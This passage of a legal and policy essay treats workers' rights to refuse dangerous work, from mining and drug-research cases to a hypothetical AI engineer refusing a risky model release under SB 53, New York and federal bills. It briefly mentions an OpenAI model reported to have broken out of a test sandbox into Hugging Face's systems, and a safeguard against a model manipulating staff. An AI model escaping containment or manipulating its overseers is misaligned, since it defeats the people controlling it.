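A ruling during the stoppage shifts much of the cost to the employer but also reduces it. If a crew of six stands idle until a Swedish inspector comes the next day, the employer loses perhaps 12 days' wages and two days' production. That could be expensive at a large plant, and the employer may have to pay even if the inspector finds nothing wrong. In Ontario the cost is usually lower because the employer can reassign the person who refused and give the job to an informed volunteer.

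An inspector's decision also helps employers. Under *Oudahar*, a British employer that relies on its own honest view of the danger may still lose. If it gets an inspector's decision first, both sides know their legal position, and an employee who was mistaken can go back to work before he loses his job. Under Canada's federal law, an employee may not keep refusing once the minister has agreed that there is no danger. If he does, he risks discipline, but he will have been warned, as Wood was not.

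The arrangement works only if inspectors come quickly. Sweden can send them the same day partly because employers rarely ask. The 51 inspections in 2025 were fewer than one in 500 of the authority's total. Ontario's refusals rose more than twentyfold within weeks in 2020, and Low described investigators there as extremely busy. If an inspector takes ten days instead of one, the Swedish crew costs its employer ten times as much, and the representative will find it harder to stop the next job.

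## Refusing work that endangers the public

OSHA's rule protects an employee who refuses to expose himself to a hazard, and the French right to withdraw covers danger to the worker's own life or health. An engineer who thinks the bridge she is designing will collapse can use neither, because the danger is to other people. Some laws also cover danger to others. American commercial drivers may refuse to drive a truck that endangers the public, and Ontario workers may refuse a task that endangers a colleague. Elsewhere, a worker who is not in danger usually has to show that a statute lets him act for other people, or that the work conflicts with a public rule.

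### Danger to a colleague or a customer

Phillip Cameron drove a 27-ton locomotive that hauled loaded coal cars through a Consolidation Coal mine. If the cars came loose, his helper, Elmer Aston, would throw a safety switch to derail them. After the union questioned this practice, the company decided in autumn 1981 that Aston should ride at the back in a ten-ton locomotive and brake any runaway cars. Both men thought the smaller locomotive was too light, and on November 2 they refused to use it and asked for the union safety committee. If its brakes had failed, only Aston would have been on the runaway train.

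The company tested the small locomotive that day and it held the cars. The men thought the test inadequate but went back to work. The company then suspended Cameron for five days. It did not discipline Aston, because he was inexperienced and had been "visibly frightened".

In *Phillip Cameron (MSHA) v. Consolidation Coal* (1985), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission reversed a judge who had dismissed Cameron's complaint. The judge found that Cameron's fear for Aston was honest and reasonable, but ruled against him because Cameron himself had been safe. The Mine Act protects a miner who exercises his rights "on behalf of himself or others", and the commissioners thought it would be anomalous if a miner could consider only his own safety when deciding whether to refuse work. They required a reasonable belief held in good faith, the same test they already applied to miners who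 feared for themselves.

They also required a "direct nexus" between the refused task and the feared injury, meaning that the miner had to be refusing so that he would not help create the danger himself. Cameron would have been pulling the cars that might break loose with Aston behind them. A miner elsewhere in the mine who stopped work in sympathy would not have that connection to the danger.

In *Consolidation Coal Company v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (1986), the Fourth Circuit saw no reason to apply a stricter, "objective" standard when a miner fears for somebody else, as the company had argued on appeal. The company's argument had some merit, since a colleague who is willing to run a risk may not want anyone refusing on his behalf. But Aston had also refused, and the strength of a miner's evidence about a brake doesn't depend on who is riding behind it.

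Cameron's case concerned a fellow miner, not the public. In Britain, section 100(1)(e) covers steps to protect "other persons" as well as the employee, and employers have argued that these must be fellow workers. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook food that he thought might harm customers. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public, as Personnel Today's *Health and safety at work legislation extends beyond the obvious dangers* reports. The law firm Thompsons, in *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, describes the decision as rejecting an overly restrictive reading.

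Paragraph (e) requires the danger to be imminent, though not necessarily to the employee. Masiak's employer could hardly have said that the danger was remote, because customers would have eaten the food soon after Masiak cooked it. He would have had more difficulty justifying his refusal if he had worked in a factory and refused to develop a recipe that might go on sale the following year.

The American statute for the nuclear industry, 42 U.S.C. 5851, protects an employee who refuses to engage in a practice made unlawful by the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act, as long as the employee has told the employer what the alleged illegality is. A technician told to sign for an inspection that nobody carried out may refuse even if the reactor is working properly. An engineer who thinks a lawful design is unsafe cannot use this clause, although other parts of the statute protect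 many reports.

The clause is unclear about honest mistakes. The words "made unlawful" suggest that the practice must actually be illegal, as under the second ground in the truck statute, whereas "alleged illegality" suggests that an allegation may be enough. A worker should quote the rule he thinks the order breaks, which satisfies the duty to identify the illegality and shows why he believed the order was illegal.

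### The saccharin dispute at Ortho

Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid diarrhoea treatment for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin at 44 times the concentration then permitted in soft drinks, and scientists disagreed about whether saccharin could cause cancer. The whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. In late March everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing formula, apparently because the marketing division had told them to.

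Ortho's next step was to prepare an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memorandum in April. On May 9 she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. She resigned in June, believing that the company was demoting her.

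Pierce sued, and Ortho asked the courts to end the case without a trial, arguing that it could dismiss an at-will employee for any reason. To decide that request, the judges assumed that Ortho had forced her out over loperamide. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey gave employees a new protection against dismissal for declining an act that would violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Judges could find such a mandate in legislation, regulations, earlier judgments and sometimes a professional code of ethics. But the court held, by six votes to one, that Pierce had not identified one.

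The main difficulty for Pierce's case was her own testimony. When Ortho's lawyer asked whether she had thought the formula unsafe, she replied, "I didn't know. The question of saccharin was one of potential harm." She called it controversial and accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer conceded in court that Pierce did not plan to call experts to show the formula was dangerous. Justice Pollock, writing for the majority, concluded that the two doctors simply differed in their medical opinions, and that no public policy forbids research on a drug that is controversial but may benefit people.

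Pollock also reasoned that Pierce "could not have harmed anyone" by continuing the work, because Ortho had not yet applied to the FDA, which would have had 30 days to block human trials. He thought the case would be very different if the FDA had rejected the formula and Ortho had insisted on testing it anyway. He also found the oath's promise to "never do harm to anyone" too general to prohibit laboratory work that could not reach a patient without the government's approval.

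His broadest argument was that "chaos would result" if each doctor's conscience could determine whether a research project went on. Employees could still refuse work they thought unethical, but their employer could dismiss them for it unless they could point to a clear mandate.

Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but dissented from how the court applied it. He listed four codes that Pierce might have used, including the Nuremberg Code on human experiments and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, along with a state law under which doctors could lose their licences for gross malpractice. Her complaint had mentioned ethical standards besides the oath without specifying them, but the court had only just created the requirement to do so. Pashman thought she should have a chance to meet it at trial.

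Pashman also denied that she had claimed a veto. She had asked to keep her job without working on loperamide, and Ortho had continued the project by reassigning staff. He did not trust the FDA to make up for her absence, because the agency might never learn that a safer formula was three months away. He asked whether she was supposed to wait "until the first infant was placed before her". Pollock had written that unethical conduct need not be imminent before an employee may refuse it, but Pashman thought the majority's reasoning required imminence.

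Pashman was right about the veto. The chaos Pollock warned of would follow only if Pierce could have stopped the whole team. The codes help her less than Pashman suggested, because they mostly govern doctors who conduct experiments on people, and she was refusing to help prepare an application. She also still had a way to prevent the harm, since she could have told the FDA about the alternative before any trial began. But the majority never explained why she should have had to lose her job for asking to work on something else.

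Pierce honestly conceded that she did not know whether Ortho's saccharin formula was harmful. The same uncertainty would not have hurt an electrician who refused to handle a cable that might be live. But the judges in Pierce's case were looking for a rule that the company would have broken, and her uncertainty about saccharin did not provide one.

### Reasonable belief in New Jersey's statute

The New Jersey Legislature replaced much of this test six years later with the *Conscientious Employee Protection Act* (1986), which took effect on September 5 of that year. In FindLaw's copy, the act forbids retaliation against an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the employee "reasonably believes" is illegal, fraudulent or criminal, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on public health, safety, welfare or the environment.

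*Pierce* had protected people who declined to do something that would violate public policy. Under the Act, it is enough that they reasonably believe it would. The Act also covers objections, so an employee need not wait for an order to refuse, and it covers punishments short of dismissal. It does not require the danger to be imminent or the employee to be exposed to it. *P.L. 1997, Chapter 98* (1997) added a ground for licensed or certified health professionals who reasonably believe that a practice amounts to improper patient care. This ground might not have helped Pierce, because the drug in that case had no patients yet.

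Myron Mehlman, Mobil's chief toxicologist, got into trouble without refusing any task. On September 27, 1989, he gave managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary a talk in Tokyo on the health hazards of petrol. One slide showed that regular petrol in Japan contained 2.5 to 3.5 percent benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. By Mehlman's account, a technical manager, Takashi Tsunemori, interrupted to say that the company's own figure was 5.7 or 5.8 percent. When Mehlman said this was far too high, Tsunemori answered that the refinery was old and would cost several hundred million dollars to change. Mehlman replied, "You reduce it or do not sell it."

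When he got home, Mobil barred him from his laboratory, and in November it dismissed him, saying he had used company resources for his wife's publishing business. The jury did not believe that explanation and awarded him about $6.9 million, half of it punitive damages. The trial judge overturned the verdict on the claim under the Act because he found no clear mandate against selling such petrol in Japan. An appeals court restored the verdict, and in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998) the Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed by four votes to two. Pollock, who wrote the *Pierce* opinion, was in the majority.

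No Japanese law in 1989 prohibited petrol with more than 5 percent benzene. The court relied mainly on a guideline that the Japanese Petroleum Association had adopted in late 1987 or early 1988, limiting benzene to less than 5 percent. Mobil's subsidiary belonged to the association, and Mobil's own lawyer had said that no member would break a voluntary guideline. The judges thought the guideline had much the same practical effect as a regulation. They also cited a Japanese limit on benzene in drinking water, an American rule requiring a poison label on products with 5 percent or more benzene, and the medical evidence, which Mobil had not disputed.

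Mehlman had to reasonably believe that the petrol was harmful to the public and that selling it was probably incompatible with some recognised source of public policy. He did not need to have the guideline in mind when he spoke. The court said that the Act's purpose is "not to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". It also did not matter that the people at risk lived in Japan, because the Act addresses retaliation, which in this case took place in New Jersey.

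The facts also show why the words "reasonably believes" matter. At trial, Tsunemori denied ever giving the figure of 5.7 or 5.8 percent. He testified that the petrol from the subsidiary's three refineries had contained between 2.1 and 4.5 percent that summer, though he accepted an average of 4.9 percent for November and December. If he was right, Mobil may have been within the guideline all along. But an employee could still reasonably believe the figure was 5.7 percent if his technical manager had told him so.

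The same leniency does not apply to the mandate. Justice O'Hern, dissenting, complained that the majority had blurred this distinction. He accepted that an employee may be mistaken about whether the company is violating public policy, but said a judge must first find that the policy exists. He thought a private association's guideline was at most company policy. American petrol had contained up to 5 percent benzene until the early 1990s, so he saw only an "emerging" policy in 1989. In his view, Mehlman, like Pierce, had disagreed with conduct that nothing clearly prohibited.

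O'Hern's point about private guidelines has some merit, because oil companies should not be able to make public policy by agreeing among themselves. The majority answered that this guideline recorded a scientific consensus that nobody disputed at trial. It would be odd to let a company promise its competitors and customers that it will stay below a safety limit and then dismiss the toxicologist who holds it to that promise. But the ruling does little to help an employee whose only support is a limit his own company set for itself.

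Both opinions agreed that the judge, not the jury, decides whether a mandate exists. An employee with a sympathetic story can therefore lose without a jury hearing it. Earlier cases the court surveyed suggest what succeeds. A pharmacist refused to close his pharmacy on the Fourth of July, and the New Jersey Superior Court let him sue because he could cite a state regulation and his profession's code. A teacher who complained about fumes in a school metal shop could cite an official safety guide that required ventilation. A nurse who refused to give dialysis to a dying patient lost because her objections were personal. A drug researcher who wanted his company to report mild liver abnormalities to the FDA immediately also lost, as the company had agreed to report them later.

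Mehlman's and Pierce's jobs both included looking for dangers. Employers later argued that the Act should not cover such employees, because they are only doing their jobs when they raise safety concerns. In *Lippman v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2015), a case brought by a doctor at a medical device maker, the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously rejected that argument. Accepting it would have excluded from the Act the employees most likely to notice a danger to the public.

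### A "substantial and specific danger"

American federal employees are covered by a different test, which several recent AI bills borrow. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects employees who disclose information they reasonably believe is evidence of wrongdoing or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Act covers reporting rather than refusing work, but its test is the most developed attempt in American law to define how serious and how likely a danger to other people must be.

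Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, who patrol parks and some roads around Washington. In November 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force was short of officers. She said traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore–Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the article appeared and dismissed her the following July.

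The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, at first ruled against her because reasonable people could disagree about police budgets. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test. The board had borrowed it from cases about gross mismanagement, where an employee must show that the policy is not reasonably debatable, but a debatable policy can still endanger the public.

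In its place, the court gave three factors, which it applied when the case returned in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010):

1. How likely is the harm?
2. When would it occur?
3. How bad would it be?

The first two affect whether the danger is specific, and the third affects whether it is substantial. A harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. A harm expected soon counts for much more than one in the distant future.

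Chambers's remark about the parkway easily met the standard because accidents are serious, they had already increased, and she had named the cause. Even her supervisor acknowledged that police staffing could affect road safety. The judges said that her expertise made her belief more reasonable, though the formal test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could have reached the same conclusion. They did not protect her statement in the same interview that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure does not describe a danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her dismissal, six and a half years after it took effect.

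The law can protect a warning about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. In one of the earlier cases the Federal Circuit collected, a designer of body armour for soldiers warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat in his design specification. The board protected the warning even though the harm depended on an enemy laying a mine and a soldier stepping on it. In another case, an employee who worked on transporting nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. The court allowed that claim to proceed because the employee had explained in detail what the training involved and what could go wrong without it.

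The court did not say how to weigh the factors. A one percent chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 100, but the warning about improbable conditions suggests that a judge may reject the first without considering how severe it would be. The body-armour case suggests otherwise, because the designer could show that the armour would fail if a soldier met a mine, even though he could not have known the chance that any particular soldier would meet one. An employee who fears a rare disaster should therefore describe the steps that would lead to it and say which have already happened.

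### What an expert needs besides an opinion

When two doctors disagree about saccharin, a judge has no good way to choose between them. The law would protect every sincere dissenter on a research team if judges deferred to the employee, and nobody if they deferred to the employer. Judges have mostly avoided the choice by asking for evidence that does not depend on either doctor's opinion, such as a published limit or an instrument reading.

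A safety limit and a measurement are most useful together. Mehlman could say that the petrol contained 5.7 percent benzene and that the industry guideline was less than 5 percent. Without the guideline, people would only have argued about how much benzene is too much. Chambers likewise had a recommended number of officers, an actual number and a rise in accidents.

Expertise is more useful for interpreting such evidence than for replacing it. A United States Steel salesman who had warned that a new product was dangerous lost a similar case in Pennsylvania in 1974, partly because he was not qualified to judge the danger. Pierce was qualified, but so was Pasquale. In the two cases the experts won, the employer hardly contested the science, which may help explain why they won. Mobil argued that its petrol contained less benzene than Mehlman thought, but did not argue that benzene was safe.

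The Mine Act requires only a reasonable belief in a hazard, so Cameron, the locomotive driver, needed no rule or measurement to support his refusal. He was worried about one identifiable man on the next trip. Judges seem to require more as the people at risk become more numerous and more distant from the work, although a mistake in these cases may kill the most people. One explanation is that a regulator is usually responsible for dangers to the public, and judges are reluctant to let a single employee overrule it. Another is that the statutes differ, and a legislature could extend Cameron's test to the public.

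Pierce could have made better use of her evidence. She might have written that the formula contained 44 times the saccharin permitted in a soft drink, that the team itself had called it unsuitable, and that three months' work could remove the problem. She could then have asked Ortho to give this information to the FDA. Under the 1986 Act, she could have cited *Mehlman*, where a drinking-water limit helped to show a public policy against benzene, and argued that the soft-drink limit showed a similar policy against giving people so much saccharin. She might still have lost, because Ortho would have replied that a few doses of medicine are not like a lifetime of soft drinks and that the FDA had not yet decided.

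Requiring an existing standard can also leave early objectors unprotected, because somebody usually has to recognise a danger before anyone writes a standard for it. Japan banned petrol with more than 5 percent benzene in 1991, two years after Mehlman objected to it. If he had given his talk in early 1987, before the industry adopted its guideline, he would still have known that benzene causes leukaemia, but he might well have lost his case.

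## What the law gives an AI developer's employee who refuses

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI developer in San Francisco is assigned to release a new model to the public on Thursday. She has read the evaluation results and believes that the model could guide a moderately skilled person through making a dangerous virus. The company's biologists disagree. On Tuesday she reports her concern to her manager. On Thursday she refuses to release the model and offers to do other work. A colleague releases it, and the company fires the engineer on Friday. She has no union contract.

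In one version of the case, the company has broken no rule: it ran the tests it had promised, published the results and decided that the risk was acceptable. In the other, it saved two weeks by skipping the outside laboratory test that its published safety framework requires before every model release. The danger is the same in both versions, but most American laws protect her refusal only in the second, if at all.

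### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids a frontier developer to punish a covered employee for giving information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a *catastrophic risk*, or that the company has violated SB 53.

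A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The engineer's virus easily fits this definition, but a model that gave hundreds of people harmful medical advice in separate conversations would not.

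SB 53's threshold concerns the size of the harm the employee fears, so she does not have to show that 50 people will probably die. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic. That is accurate for reports of danger, but an employee who reports that the company has violated SB 53 does not have to meet the threshold.

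The law may not cover someone in her job anyway. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who the law protects. The final version covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The colleague who ran the virus evaluation qualifies, but an engineer whose job is to launch products may not.

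SB 53 does not protect refusals, and refusing can weaken a claim based on a report. If the engineer shows that Tuesday's report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. The company might struggle to find such a reason if she had only made the report, but it can point to her refusal of a direct instruction on Thursday.

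An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, helps her more in the second version. It protects employees in any role who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate state or federal law. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Releasing the model without the outside test would therefore violate state law, and she may refuse to do it. Mehlman, the Mobil toxicologist, had to persuade a court that an industry guideline on benzene counted as public policy. She would not need to make that argument, because SB 53 makes the company's own framework binding.

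This protection has two weaknesses. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that an employee who relies on the refusal clause must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. If the outside laboratory had tested the model without her knowledge, she would lose even if her mistake was reasonable. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it removed the outside test from the framework on Wednesday, her refusal on Thursday might have no legal basis.

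In the first version, section 1102.5 does not protect her. She could sue for wrongful dismissal in breach of public policy, as Grace Pierce did in New Jersey over the saccharin formula, but she would again have to identify a legal rule that the company had broken.

### New York and Illinois

The engineer would be much better off in the company's New York office. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that she reasonably believes violates the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The second ground requires no illegality, so it covers her refusal in the first version if she can explain how the release would lead to the harm in enough detail to make the danger specific. She needs only a reasonable belief, so the biologists' disagreement does not automatically defeat her claim.

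This New York law comes closer than any other law now in force in the United States to applying the ordinary refusal standard to an AI developer's employee, although legislators did not write it for AI. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. It will mainly add duties for developers, which will give employees more rules to cite.

Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026, but its general whistleblower law is probably more useful to an employee who refuses. Since January 2025, that law has protected an employee who refuses to take part in an activity she believes in good faith would violate state or federal law, so an honest mistake about the law does not necessarily cost her that protection. The law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, but it does not protect refusals on that ground. Sayidali and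 colleagues overlook this protection for reports of danger when they name New York as the only exception among states that mostly protect reports of violations.

### OSHA's rule and section 7

OSHA's refusal rule does not cover the engineer because nothing in the office threatens her, so there is no need to consider the rule's five conditions. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act does not protect her report to her manager either, because the report concerned the company's customers and the public, not workplace safety. By contrast, a technician told to handle live pathogens without the right protective equipment during a biological evaluation would have an ordinary OSHA case.

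Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which protected the Baltimore machinists, looks more promising if several engineers refuse together. But it protects employees who act for their own mutual aid, usually over pay or working conditions. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board declined to protect nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because it found they had acted out of concern for the residents. Engineers who refuse a release to protect the public could expect the same result. They would have a better case if they also objected to something that affected them as employees, such as 90-hour weeks that left no time for proper testing.

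Section 7 also excludes supervisors, so a team leader who can hire or discipline people has no protection under it. It generally does not protect employees who stay at work but refuse some of their tasks, because the Board treats that as a partial strike. Offering to do other tasks could therefore hurt the engineer under section 7, even though it is good evidence of honesty under OSHA's rule.

### Bills in Congress

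No federal statute in force protects AI employees as such, but some may have protection because their employer is a federal contractor. Existing law forbids contractors to punish employees for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress Docket's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* describes a bill that would extend this protection to employees who refuse certain orders. The Senate passed a new version in May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). An employee of a developer with government contracts would need to check whether it has become law.

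The main bill on AI developers' employees is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors who tell a regulator, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act about something they reasonably believe is an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also protect taking part in investigations, but it does not mention refusing work.

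In the first version of the case, the engineer's report to her manager would probably qualify, though the company would argue that asking its biologists was an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that the phrase makes an employee prove both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. The objection somewhat overstates the difficulty, since the bill protects an employee who reasonably *believes* that the conduct amounts to a violation. She would still need grounds for thinking the response inadequate, for example that the biologists had tested an earlier version of the model. She would not need such grounds under a law limited to the danger itself.

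An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation statute whose procedure the Senate bill borrows allows only 90 days for that. If the department had not decided her complaint within 180 days, she could go to court, even if her contract had an arbitration clause. The six-year time limit that Gitau and colleagues list applies to that lawsuit, not to the complaint.

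The same procedure would give her refusal little protection, because the burden of proof works much as it does under SB 53. Her employer could cite the refusal, which nobody would dispute, as its reason for dismissing her. Even without a refusal, an employer's motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

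In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gives the idea its best chance of a vote. The amendment will have no effect unless Congress keeps it in the final law, and even then it would protect employees for reporting rather than for refusing work.

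The whistleblower provision in section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, covers reports of violations of law but not of lawful dangers. It would therefore not protect the engineer's report in the first version, let alone her refusal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace the three states' laws on frontier developers. If it did, an employee might lose the state rule that made her refusal lawful.

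The sponsors dropped the whistleblower provision from the bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace The FRONTIER Act* calls this a loss and the provision the best thought out in the earlier draft, because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign it away. The July bill did create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model, to the Commerce Department. The engineer could have used it, but only after an incident, and nothing in the bill stopped the company from punishing her for doing so.

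Congress now has three larger proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws, so New York's protection for refusals would survive. Its comparison of the proposals covers licensing, evaluations, liability and emergency powers, but not protection for employees. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but doesn't mention staff who report or refuse.

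These bills could still help the engineer indirectly by outlawing some dangerous releases that are now legal. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards. If her company ignored either requirement, section 1102.5 would protect her in California, because it already covers employees who refuse to help break federal law. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do less for her. All three are still proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

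### A proposal to protect refusals

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), proposed amendments to Grassley's bill that would add the missing protection. The amendments would protect anyone who refuses a directive she "reasonably believes" would require her to violate a federal law or an AI-related state law. The idea comes from the statute that protects federal employees.

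In the second version of the case, this would improve on California's law. The engineer would keep her protection even if the outside laboratory had tested the model without her knowledge, because she would have reasonable grounds to think the release broke SB 53. Another of their amendments would create a presumption of retaliation whenever an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected act. A dismissal the day after a refusal would fall within that period.

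The first version would not protect her. She believes that the release could kill people, but she does not believe that it is illegal, and evidence about the virus would not change her view of the law. An employee in her position might be tempted to search the statutes for a rule that the company could have broken, even though that has little to do with her reason for refusing. The same version would protect a colleague who refused to publish a harmless model because a form was missing.

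Lawful dangers are also AI employees' main complaint. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Grassley's bill would protect employees who report such risks, but the proposed amendment would not protect those who refuse work because of them, perhaps because its drafters kept to a precedent Congress had already accepted.

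The table applies each law to the engineer, assuming that she works in the state concerned and that her beliefs are honest and reasonable.

| Law or proposal | Report of a lawful danger | Refusal of a lawful release | Refusal of a release that breaks the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Protected if her job includes managing serious risks | Not protected | Not protected |
| California, section 1102.5 | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the release would actually break the law |
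| New York, section 740 | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected on the same condition | Protected |
| Illinois whistleblower law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected | Protected |
| OSHA's refusal rule | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Section 7 | Doubtful, even with colleagues | Doubtful, even with colleagues | Doubtful, even with colleagues |
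| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| The same bill with the July 2026 amendments | Protected | Not protected | Protected |

### Britain and the European Union

European Union law protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the protection would cover an employee who reported that a company had released such a model without doing this. But the EU's whistleblowing directive covers reports, not refusals, and national employment law mostly decides what happens to someone who refuses a task. The British test for reports is easier to meet. An employee need only reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show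 that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered. If she refused to release a model, she could argue that this was an appropriate step to protect "other persons" under section 100(1)(e) of the Employment Rights Act. *Masiak*, the case of a chef who refused to cook suspect food, extended that phrase to the public. But she would struggle to show that she reasonably believed the danger was imminent if it was a virus that somebody might make next year. An engineer who refused to start a hacking test because its isolation from the internet was faulty would have a stronger claim. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of such a test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

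### What developers promise their staff

The leading AI developers' published policies have focused on reporting concerns, unlike the stop-work programmes of oil and construction companies. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, told employees to use that policy if they thought the company was breaching the framework. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation for doing so, and no non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation of the code or the law.

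Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy, in those versions, provided for an employee who declines to take part in a release, and neither let ordinary staff halt one. The engineer could use these channels on Tuesday, but on Thursday she would have to rely on her manager's goodwill. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports from covered employees and to give each person who reports a monthly update on the company's response, but a monthly update is of limited use to someone whose model goes public in two days.

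An AI company may also hold more of an employee's money than a construction firm usually does. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by declining to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Grassley's bill would award employees double their lost pay but does not mention shares, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether employees can recover shares that had not yet vested. Dismissal can do even more harm to employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job, so the same group proposed forbidding retaliation through immigration status.

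Under the present rules, the engineer's most useful step is to email her manager on Tuesday and ask whether someone else can do the release. If he agrees, she has permission, so there is no refusal to punish. If he says no, she knows before Thursday that she needs a lawyer, and the email is evidence of what she feared and when she said so.

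## Writing a reasonable-belief rule for AI developers

A law or company policy could protect the engineer in San Francisco, who otherwise has only her manager's goodwill. Its drafters must decide what she has to believe, how close the danger must be, and what happens to the release while someone checks her concern. Several researchers have proposed ways to stop dangerous work at AI developers, but they have said more about who may stop it than about what that person must believe.

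### Proposals for stop-work authority

The most detailed proposal for ordinary staff is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). It concerns a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work. Any technical employee, however junior, could halt a training run if she suspected an extreme and imminent danger. She would contact a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the halt. While on duty, that colleague would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt in a report within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project's board would make the final decision on restarting.

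A footnote in the proposal notes that *Whirlpool* protects only a worker who refuses his own duties, not one who halts a whole project. It adds that people would probably dispute what counts as a reasonable belief in danger from AI, and leaves that question open.

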